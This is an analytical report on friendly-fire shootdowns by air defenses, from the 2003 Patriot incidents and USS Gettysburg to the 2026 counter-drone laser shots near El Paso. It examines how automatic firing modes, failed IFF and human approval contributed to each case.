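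By 2003, the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. Over 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

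### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes an inquiry that had access to the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from American witnesses.

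The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its software marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. On the screen, it appeared to be coming straight at the crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and launched. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such missiles in self-defense, and a separate US investigation also found that they had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

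The British summary doesn't name the firing mode. It describes a crew that made a decision and launched, which fits semi-automatic mode better than automatic. It also says the crew was operating "autonomously", but this means the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was firing by itself.

The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq could have had, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria, so when the crew checked IFF before firing, they were mostly repeating a test the software had already applied.

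The Tornado didn't reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted Mode 4 had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but the crew didn't know theirs had failed and so had no reason to use it.

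The battery's IFF system also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1 as well.

The crew also knew little about the air traffic around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry concluded that a wider picture of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly jet whose IFF had failed.

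If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early, and had spent little time teaching them to recognize false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous because they believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

### The Patriot radar hit by an F-16

On March 24, a Patriot battery's radar mistakenly tracked a US Air Force F-16. The pilot got a warning that a radar had locked onto the jet and attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes the attack as a response to the tracking. According to the Defense Science Board, the Americans in the air believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

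Much less is public about this case. The panel's summary doesn't give the battery's firing mode, how its software had classified the F-16, the state of the jet's IFF or how much time the pilot had. The Patriot launched nothing. The pilot decided to fire after misidentifying a radar on the ground, and the IFF check that air defenders make on aircraft isn't meant to identify ground radars.

### The Navy F/A-18

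After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on a Patriot radar, and the software classified it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in their automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

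The interceptor was heading for a ballistic missile that did not exist. As it neared the missile's expected position, it turned on its own seeker, which detected a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board's summary gives a simpler version, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for IFF because, if Hawley is right, there was no aircraft at the false track's position to answer a query, so a working transponder on the F/A-18 might not have corrected the label. Neither account states whether the jet's transponder was working. The panel found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

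Both accounts also omit the time available. According to Hawley, ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step. In this case, the only human decision before launch was an order that the director misunderstood.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that even the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. To use an abort button, an operator has to realize that the weapon has fired and that the target is wrong, and the director had expected neither.

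The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the war didn't test whether the rule was workable. Hawley thinks it often wouldn't have been, because such missiles leave so little time to respond. A similar restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

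### Hawley on supervising automation without training

In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defense asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the console. The military required "positive human control" over such systems but never clearly defined it. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met when "a warm body" was at the control station.

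He gives several reasons why supervision fails. People can't stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens. If the software has been right for months, they stop checking it. People who only monitor a system also lose touch with it, so they notice problems later and take longer to regain control. The Patriot crews had to work out what was happening and judge the software's answer within the same minute.

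After 1991, the Army cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. It tested them mainly on rote drills, so they coped badly with unfamiliar situations, which the software also handled badly.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army began teaching crews to question the software's labels and added oversight of the decision to fire, but it did not lengthen training much. During later tests of Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of errors, especially when events did not follow the script.

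Hawley, an insider, had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so the shootdowns confirmed an opinion he already held. He also doesn't compare well-trained crews with poorly trained ones. However, one of the Army's own investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. His explanation also fits the attack on Tower 22, where a tired crew with very few tracks to watch failed to assess the attacking drone's track.

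He would keep automatic modes. He considers a high level of automation necessary against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, and he warns that operators who trust automation too little could also fail, by holding the system back.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew of two ejected just before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet and fell into the sea. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

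The ship's captain decided to shoot because he believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, who had attacked the carrier's group with missiles and drones that night. Investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Aegis, the ship's combat system, fired automatically.

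The captain was working from a badly distorted picture:

- The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.
- The two jets carried the label "unknown" instead of "friendly".
- The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch didn't know that it wasn't working.
- Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, had been down for about three hours that evening and had failed repeatedly in the days before.
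- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The radar on the early warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

A track that doesn't reply to IFF looks hostile to sailors who think that their IFF works and that every friendly aircraft has landed. The Tornado's transponder failed without warning its crew, and a system aboard the Gettysburg was faulty. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire took the lack of a reply, which broken equipment had caused, as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

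Still, the captain had some reason to doubt that the aircraft was hostile. Earlier that night, commanders had sent jets from the strike mission to defend against drones and missiles, and he had called his superiors to object. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Times, 2025).

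None of the reports gives the time he had for each decision, but the two launches came within about a minute. Around the time of the first launch, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had labelled a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the staff's watch took almost five minutes to order the ship to cease fire. The Navy lets ships fire on their own initiative because a commander can object, but here the objection came minutes after both launches.

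The Washington Times reports that the second missile "deactivated" before it could hit, but doesn't explain whether someone on the ship deactivated it. According to TWZ, sailors ignored or failed to hear calls to cease fire.

The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defense, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew had no part in planning that night's strikes. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means a sailor who sees a mistake speaks up and keeps objecting until someone listens.

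A Navy officer told reporters that the service had found the same IFF software problem across its surface ships, TWZ reported. The fault could therefore have misled other captains too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

### Later cases and whose weapons fired

In the worst recent loss, which involved an ally's weapons, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran. All six people aboard ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, states that Kuwaiti air defenses shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

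The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three F-15Es, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. The term "air defenses" suggests missiles launched from the ground, and early rumors blamed a Patriot, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* says video of the jets fits small missiles fired from behind, as a fighter would fire them. Janes has called the report of a single fighter uncorroborated. Either way, the weapons were Kuwaiti, and a pilot probably fired them.

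In the most recent case, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, after what CENTCOM calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, as Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Iranian drones and missiles had earlier threatened ships and US forces in the area. The pilot is in good condition. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. CENTCOM's assessment is preliminary, and the command has not explained how the other aircraft came to target the F-16.

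In February 2024, a German frigate fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, but both missed, according to *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024).

There appears to be no confirmed case since the Gettysburg incident of a US ground- or ship-based weapon bringing down a friendly aircraft, apart from the border agency's drone that the military shot down with a laser in Texas. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran up to early October, and attributes only the three F-15Es to friendly fire. But 45 of the 81 are MQ-9 drones, and the list does not explain how each was lost, so it cannot rule out that a US crew shot one down by mistake.

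### The causes compared

The table covers the four cases with US air defenses on at least one side. It omits the Kuwaiti shootdown and the December F-16 loss because investigators have not published the causes.

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | Patriot radar, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Yes, as an anti-radiation missile | Yes, as an enemy battery | Yes, as a ballistic missile | Yes, as cruise missiles |
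| Failed IFF | Yes, on the jet; the battery also lacked codes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, on the ship |
| Poor sharing of tracks | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Yes |
| Training | Yes | Not reported | Yes, according to Hawley | Yes |
| Workload | One minute to decide, but no sign of many targets | Not reported | Little time, one false target | Yes, during an attack |
| Automatic mode fired | Probably not | No, a pilot fired | Yes | No sign of it |

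Wrong classification is the only cause that appears in every column, but that is almost true by definition, since people rarely fire at an aircraft they know to be friendly. The other rows are more useful, showing that training and track sharing were factors in most of the cases and that an automatic mode fired in only one.

The Defense Science Board also found that track sharing was generally weak in 2003. The links and software for combining tracks from Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars were "simply not there", and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Navy had such a link in 2024, but it kept failing.

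### Does automation cause friendly fire?

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of the Patriot, but it listed the automatic protocol third among the problems, after poor IFF (identification friend or foe) and weak sharing of tracks. It also said that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed. Some reporting focused on autonomy. SpaceNews, for example, summarized the board as finding that the Patriots had "too much autonomy".

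The shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 is the best evidence for the claim. In semi-automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers would only have readied them. Someone would still have had to authorize the shot, which might have saved the pilot. But an operator who trusted the software might also have approved the engagement, as the crew that fired at the Tornado probably did.

Software misclassified the aircraft in both of the 2003 shootdowns, so automation contributed to the Tornado's loss even if a person launched the missile. Removing the automatic firing mode would not have prevented the misclassification.

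Friendly fire also occurs without such software. In April 1994, US F-15 pilots shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO, 1997). The pilots' IFF queries had failed, and they visually misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi gunships, according to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*. Automation is therefore one of several causes, and it does the most harm when the software's label is wrong and nobody can question it.

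### Does human approval prevent it?

Human approval does not always prevent friendly fire. A captain approved the shots from the Gettysburg, pilots decided to fire in 1994, a naval officer gave the order in the 1996 Phalanx accident, and a crew with a minute to decide launched the missile that hit the Tornado.

The weaker claim that approval makes friendly fire less likely could still be true, depending on what the approver knows that the software doesn't. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the software's label and an IFF check that the label already included. A call to headquarters might have given them new information, such as the British jets' return route, but their equipment made calling difficult. The Gettysburg's captain had several sources, but most were faulty, and the belief that every aircraft had landed made their errors seem to confirm one another.

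An operator who has to approve attacks on nine drones in 90 seconds has ten seconds for each, a sixth of the time the Patriot crew had and hardly enough to call anyone. If the operator can only look at the software's label and click, approval adds delay and makes someone accountable, but it doesn't protect much against mistakes.

Human approval of each shot could be more valuable against slow drones that come one at a time, because the crew then has time to ask whether a friendly drone is due. Commanders can also prevent mistakes earlier, with measures that protect aircraft whether a person or a program fires. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after takeoff, which would probably have exposed the Tornado's fault before the jet returned. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors.

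### What so few cases can establish

Investigators write long reports about shootdowns, but rarely about aircraft that a crew correctly left alone. The public record of the Tornado case therefore doesn't show how often operators prevent mistaken shots. They could be rejecting nine out of ten false alarms, and so preventing about nine mistaken shots for each one they approve, or they could be approving everything and preventing none.

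According to Hawley, US Patriot units made 11 engagements in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, but with so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Hawley doesn't say which of the nine successful engagements were automatic, so it's impossible to tell whether automatic engagements went wrong more often than those an operator approved.

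The same record looks far better when measured against the number of friendly aircraft. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had been able to see all 41,000 flights, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to misidentify one, and two shootdowns would be less than one error per million. Most units saw far fewer flights than that, so the real rate was higher. But the panel pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone.

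There isn't even a rough count of the Navy's engagements. Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but not how many missiles the ships fired in response or how often a crew held fire on a friendly jet. The Gettysburg's crew held fire on a third jet, but the published accounts don't explain what prevented the shot.

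## Risks to civilian aircraft

Civilian pilots can do less than military pilots to protect themselves from air defenses. Their aircraft don't carry military IFF, and they rarely know where a counter-drone weapon is or when its crew will fire. Their safety depends on the weapon's crew and, in the United States, on the FAA, which manages the airspace. There is no public record of a US counter-drone weapon hitting a civilian aircraft with people aboard. But in 1988 the crew of a Navy cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, and in February 2026 the FAA twice closed airspace in Texas because of a military laser.

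### The dangers and what protection costs

Jammers can interfere with civilian aircraft. An aircraft can also be mistaken for a drone, cross the line of fire, or be hit by a stray shot or falling debris. Most of the safeguards take time to carry out.

A counter-drone crew may mistake a civilian aircraft for a drone. Speed doesn't reliably distinguish them, because a Shahed-type drone at 140 mph is about as fast as many light aircraft and not much slower than an airliner about to land. Software can compare a radar track with ADS-B broadcasts almost instantly, but some light aircraft don't broadcast, and to identify those the crew needs a camera or a call to air traffic control. A 30-second call takes up a third of a 90-second window. A direct line to the controllers shortens the call if it works. After a near miss at Reagan National Airport in May 2025, officials discovered that the hotline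 between the airport's tower and the Pentagon's helipad had not worked for years, according to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026).

An aircraft that the crew has identified correctly can still cross the line of fire. A base can block a weapon from firing toward a runway or flight path, but the crew must then wait for any drone in that sector to leave. A drone flying at 30 meters per second needs about 12 seconds to cross a 20-degree sector at a distance of 1 km. An automatic cut-off blocks the weapon only while an aircraft is close to the line of fire. If the limit is one degree on either side, an airliner crossing 10 km away at 130 meters per second blocks the weapon for less than three seconds.

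Shells that miss the drone keep going. C-RAM's shells destroy themselves, which does not delay firing, but they can hit an aircraft first. If they average 800 meters per second and last three seconds, shells fired upward at 30 degrees reach a height of about 1.2 km. An airliner on a normal three-degree approach is below that height for the last 23 km before the runway. Self-destruction therefore mainly protects people on the ground, and the gun still needs a blocked sector or airspace clear of other aircraft.

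A laser crew can switch off the beam at once, but the light doesn't stop at any set distance. The Army laser used in Texas has a power of 20 kilowatts, according to C4ISRNET (2026). If its beam spread to one meter across before reaching an aircraft, it would still be about 25 times as intense as full sunlight. That might do little to a metal skin in a second or two, but it could injure a pilot's eyes. A laser crew needs the same cut-offs and blocked sectors as a gun crew, with the same delays.

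Falling debris can hit parked aircraft or land on a runway, where an engine can suck it in. A drone shot down at 120 meters takes about five seconds to fall and may travel 150 meters forward in that time. To keep it off a runway, the crew has to hold fire for about seven seconds, from when the drone is 150 meters short of the runway until it has crossed. If debris lands on the runway anyway, the airport has to stop landings there until someone clears it.

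Closing the airspace removes most of these risks, but only if the FAA does it in advance, because pilots already in the area need minutes to leave. Closures also disrupt other flights. When the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for about eight hours in February 2026, airlines cancelled 14 flights and several medical flights had to take other routes.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, and its normal route to Dubai took it toward the ship.

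The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and replying with a civilian IFF code. But sailors had reported that it was descending toward the ship, and one had reported a military code. That code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the sailor had left his IFF query pointed. The investigators blamed the errors largely on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The displays also made a climb hard to recognize, because an operator had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen.

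Other safeguards failed too. A sailor looked for the plane in a timetable but missed it. The flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship broadcast warnings on emergency frequencies but had no radio for the channels civilian controllers were using to talk to the pilots.

The captain, Will Rogers, had just under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than twice the 90 seconds in the quadcopter example, and he had only one aircraft to judge. Requiring his approval didn't protect the airliner because he relied on his crew's reports, which contradicted the recorded data. A program that warned him the aircraft was climbing might have saved it. But a system set to fire automatically on any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas could also have shot it down.

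### The laser shots near El Paso and Fort Hancock

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) personnel fired a military laser at a flying object near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport. Defense Secretary Hegseth had approved transferring the weapon to CBP, and troops had trained its staff, according to sources cited in DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026). The troops were not authorized to shoot down drones in that area. No public account identifies who approved the shot, though it was presumably someone at CBP.

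CBP believed it was firing a laser at a drone flown by a Mexican cartel. The object now appears to have been a Mylar party balloon, according to a US official who spoke to NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The official said that CBP shot it down, but *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that the laser hit nothing.

Late on February 10, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, but reopened it the next morning. The administration blamed a cartel drone, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that "the threat has been neutralized". News outlets reported that the FAA was worried about the laser. It had agreed to lift the closure if the Pentagon delayed further testing until the FAA had reviewed the weapon's safety, according to Reuters and other media cited by The Jerusalem Post. This explanation is better supported, because the FAA said the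 Pentagon had not supplied the data it needed for a risk assessment, according to Duckworth's letter, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told lawmakers that the operation "was not well coordinated".

The agencies also disagreed about the law. The Pentagon and CBP told congressional aides that they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for the Pentagon's top homeland defense post, took the same position at a Senate hearing and said that the agencies had coordinated for 14 months before the event. Duckworth replied that section 130i, the main counter-drone statute, requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace before the Pentagon uses its authority. Both could be right, because a duty to assess the risk together doesn't necessarily give the FAA a veto. But if the FAA lacked the data, the agencies had not completed that assessment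 despite 14 months of coordination.

About two weeks later and 50 miles to the southeast, soldiers shot down CBP's own drone near Fort Hancock. The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026) reports that the drone was small and that the soldiers used a LOCUST laser, the design on which the Army's weapon is based. DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* cites sources who said the military's border task force was authorized to fire this time and who dated the shootdown to February 25, a day earlier than Funk and Toropin do. No public account names the officer who approved the shot. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, with no commercial aircraft nearby.

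The FAA had not finished assessing the laser before the El Paso shot. The military had reportedly coordinated with the FAA before the Fort Hancock shot but didn't know about CBP's flight, so FAA approval of the laser would not have prevented that mistake.

At a classified briefing on March 4, agency leaders acknowledged serious failures, according to a letter by Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). Cantwell wrote that the El Paso deployment "likely violated the law", and Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate. Both are Democrats, but the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, also said coordination had fallen far short.

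### What the laser tests covered

On March 7 and 8, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force and the FAA tested the Army laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers fired it at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds at its maximum effective range and found no structural damage, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026). A beam does more damage at shorter distances, and the agencies haven't released the results from the other distances they tested. An intact fuselage also doesn't show that the beam is safe for pilots. The tests were meant to inform a separate analysis of aircrew eye safety, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*.

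The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and the laser shut itself off when it picked up their ADS-B signals. It once shut off unexpectedly because a plane heading for Albuquerque, though far beyond the laser's reach, had come within about one degree of the line to the target.

Officials found this reassuring, but it also shows that a cut-off can delay the weapon's crew. At 100 km, a zone of one degree on either side of the beam is 3.5 km wide. An airliner takes 27 seconds to cross it, and in that time a drone flying at 30 meters per second comes 800 meters closer. The delay can therefore be longest for the most distant aircraft, which are in the least danger. Engineers could program the software to ignore distant aircraft, but it would then depend on the positions those aircraft broadcast.

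Besides checking ADS-B, the laser's software confirms, after the operator presses "fire", that the beam points away from "keep-out" zones and that the laser has locked onto a target, according to an executive of the manufacturer, AV, quoted by C4ISRNET. Any failed check blocks the shot. None of the checks establishes whose drone the target is. Balloons don't transmit ADS-B and small drones normally don't either, so the ADS-B cut-off probably wouldn't have stopped either of the February shots.

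### The April agreement and the November memorandum

On April 10, the FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement on the laser. The FAA said the administration would apply the same safety assessment method from the start to other systems used in the United States. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that the task force declined to provide the text of the agreement. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) reports that the agreement allows pre-approved use of counter-drone tools under defined conditions, which would reduce the need for emergency airspace closures. C4ISRNET notes that the agreement doesn't appear to settle who has the final say when the responsibilities of the military, CBP and the FAA overlap.

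In late August, the border task force shot down three drones with the laser, the first cartel-linked drones it had downed this way (Lopez, *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, 2026). The task force judged them hostile because they were supporting activities that physically threatened US personnel, according to the official release, which doesn't identify who made that judgment (DVIDS, *Joint Task Force*, 2026). Within two weeks the laser had brought down 11 drones, and military officials reported a 75% drop in drones probing the border (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026).

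Eleven drones are too few to prove that the arrangement is safe. Even if one engagement in ten endangered an aircraft, there would be a 31% chance that none of the 11 did. Aircraft are also fairly easy to protect at the border, because the FAA has a temporary flight restriction there, according to Newsroom America. A crew beside a city airport would have many more aircraft to avoid.

On November 9, Vincent reported in DefenseScoop that the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice had signed a memorandum of understanding on counter-drone systems. Under the memorandum, the FAA is to review proposed systems quickly, assess their safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. If the FAA thinks more protection is necessary, it can act on its own, for example by restricting airspace. The agencies didn't publish the memorandum either.

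Their summary doesn't mention any power for the FAA to forbid the use of a weapon. If the agencies disagree, the FAA's remedy may still be to close the airspace, as it did over El Paso, which keeps airliners out but doesn't prevent the use of the laser. An early review should make such a standoff less likely, but it has to be thorough, and Vincent reported that Hegseth is pressing Pentagon officials for speed.

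### Whether software may fire by itself in US airspace

The published air safety rules neither forbid nor authorize automatic firing. The FAA reviews whether a weapon endangers aircraft, not who selects the target. The "pre-approved use" in the April agreement probably means that the FAA doesn't have to clear each use, though a person might still have to approve every shot.

The FAA assessed a laser that fires after an operator presses a button. Firing without that step would be a different use of the weapon, so the Pentagon would presumably need a new assessment. The Pentagon has already tested more automation. Lopez reports Hegseth as saying that a directed-energy system at White Sands in June had "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats. That test was on a missile range, and Hegseth's description leaves open whether a person approved the targets.

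Directive 3000.09 allows some supervised automatic fire against a mass attack on a staffed US base, and probably some automatic jamming. It apparently does not allow automatic fire at a lone surveillance drone without senior review. An automatic jammer would still have to satisfy the FAA's concerns about navigation equipment.

The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it would not have governed the CBP staff who fired the borrowed laser near El Paso. The April agreement or the November memorandum may set limits for them, including a ban on automatic firing, but neither text has been published, so outsiders can't check.
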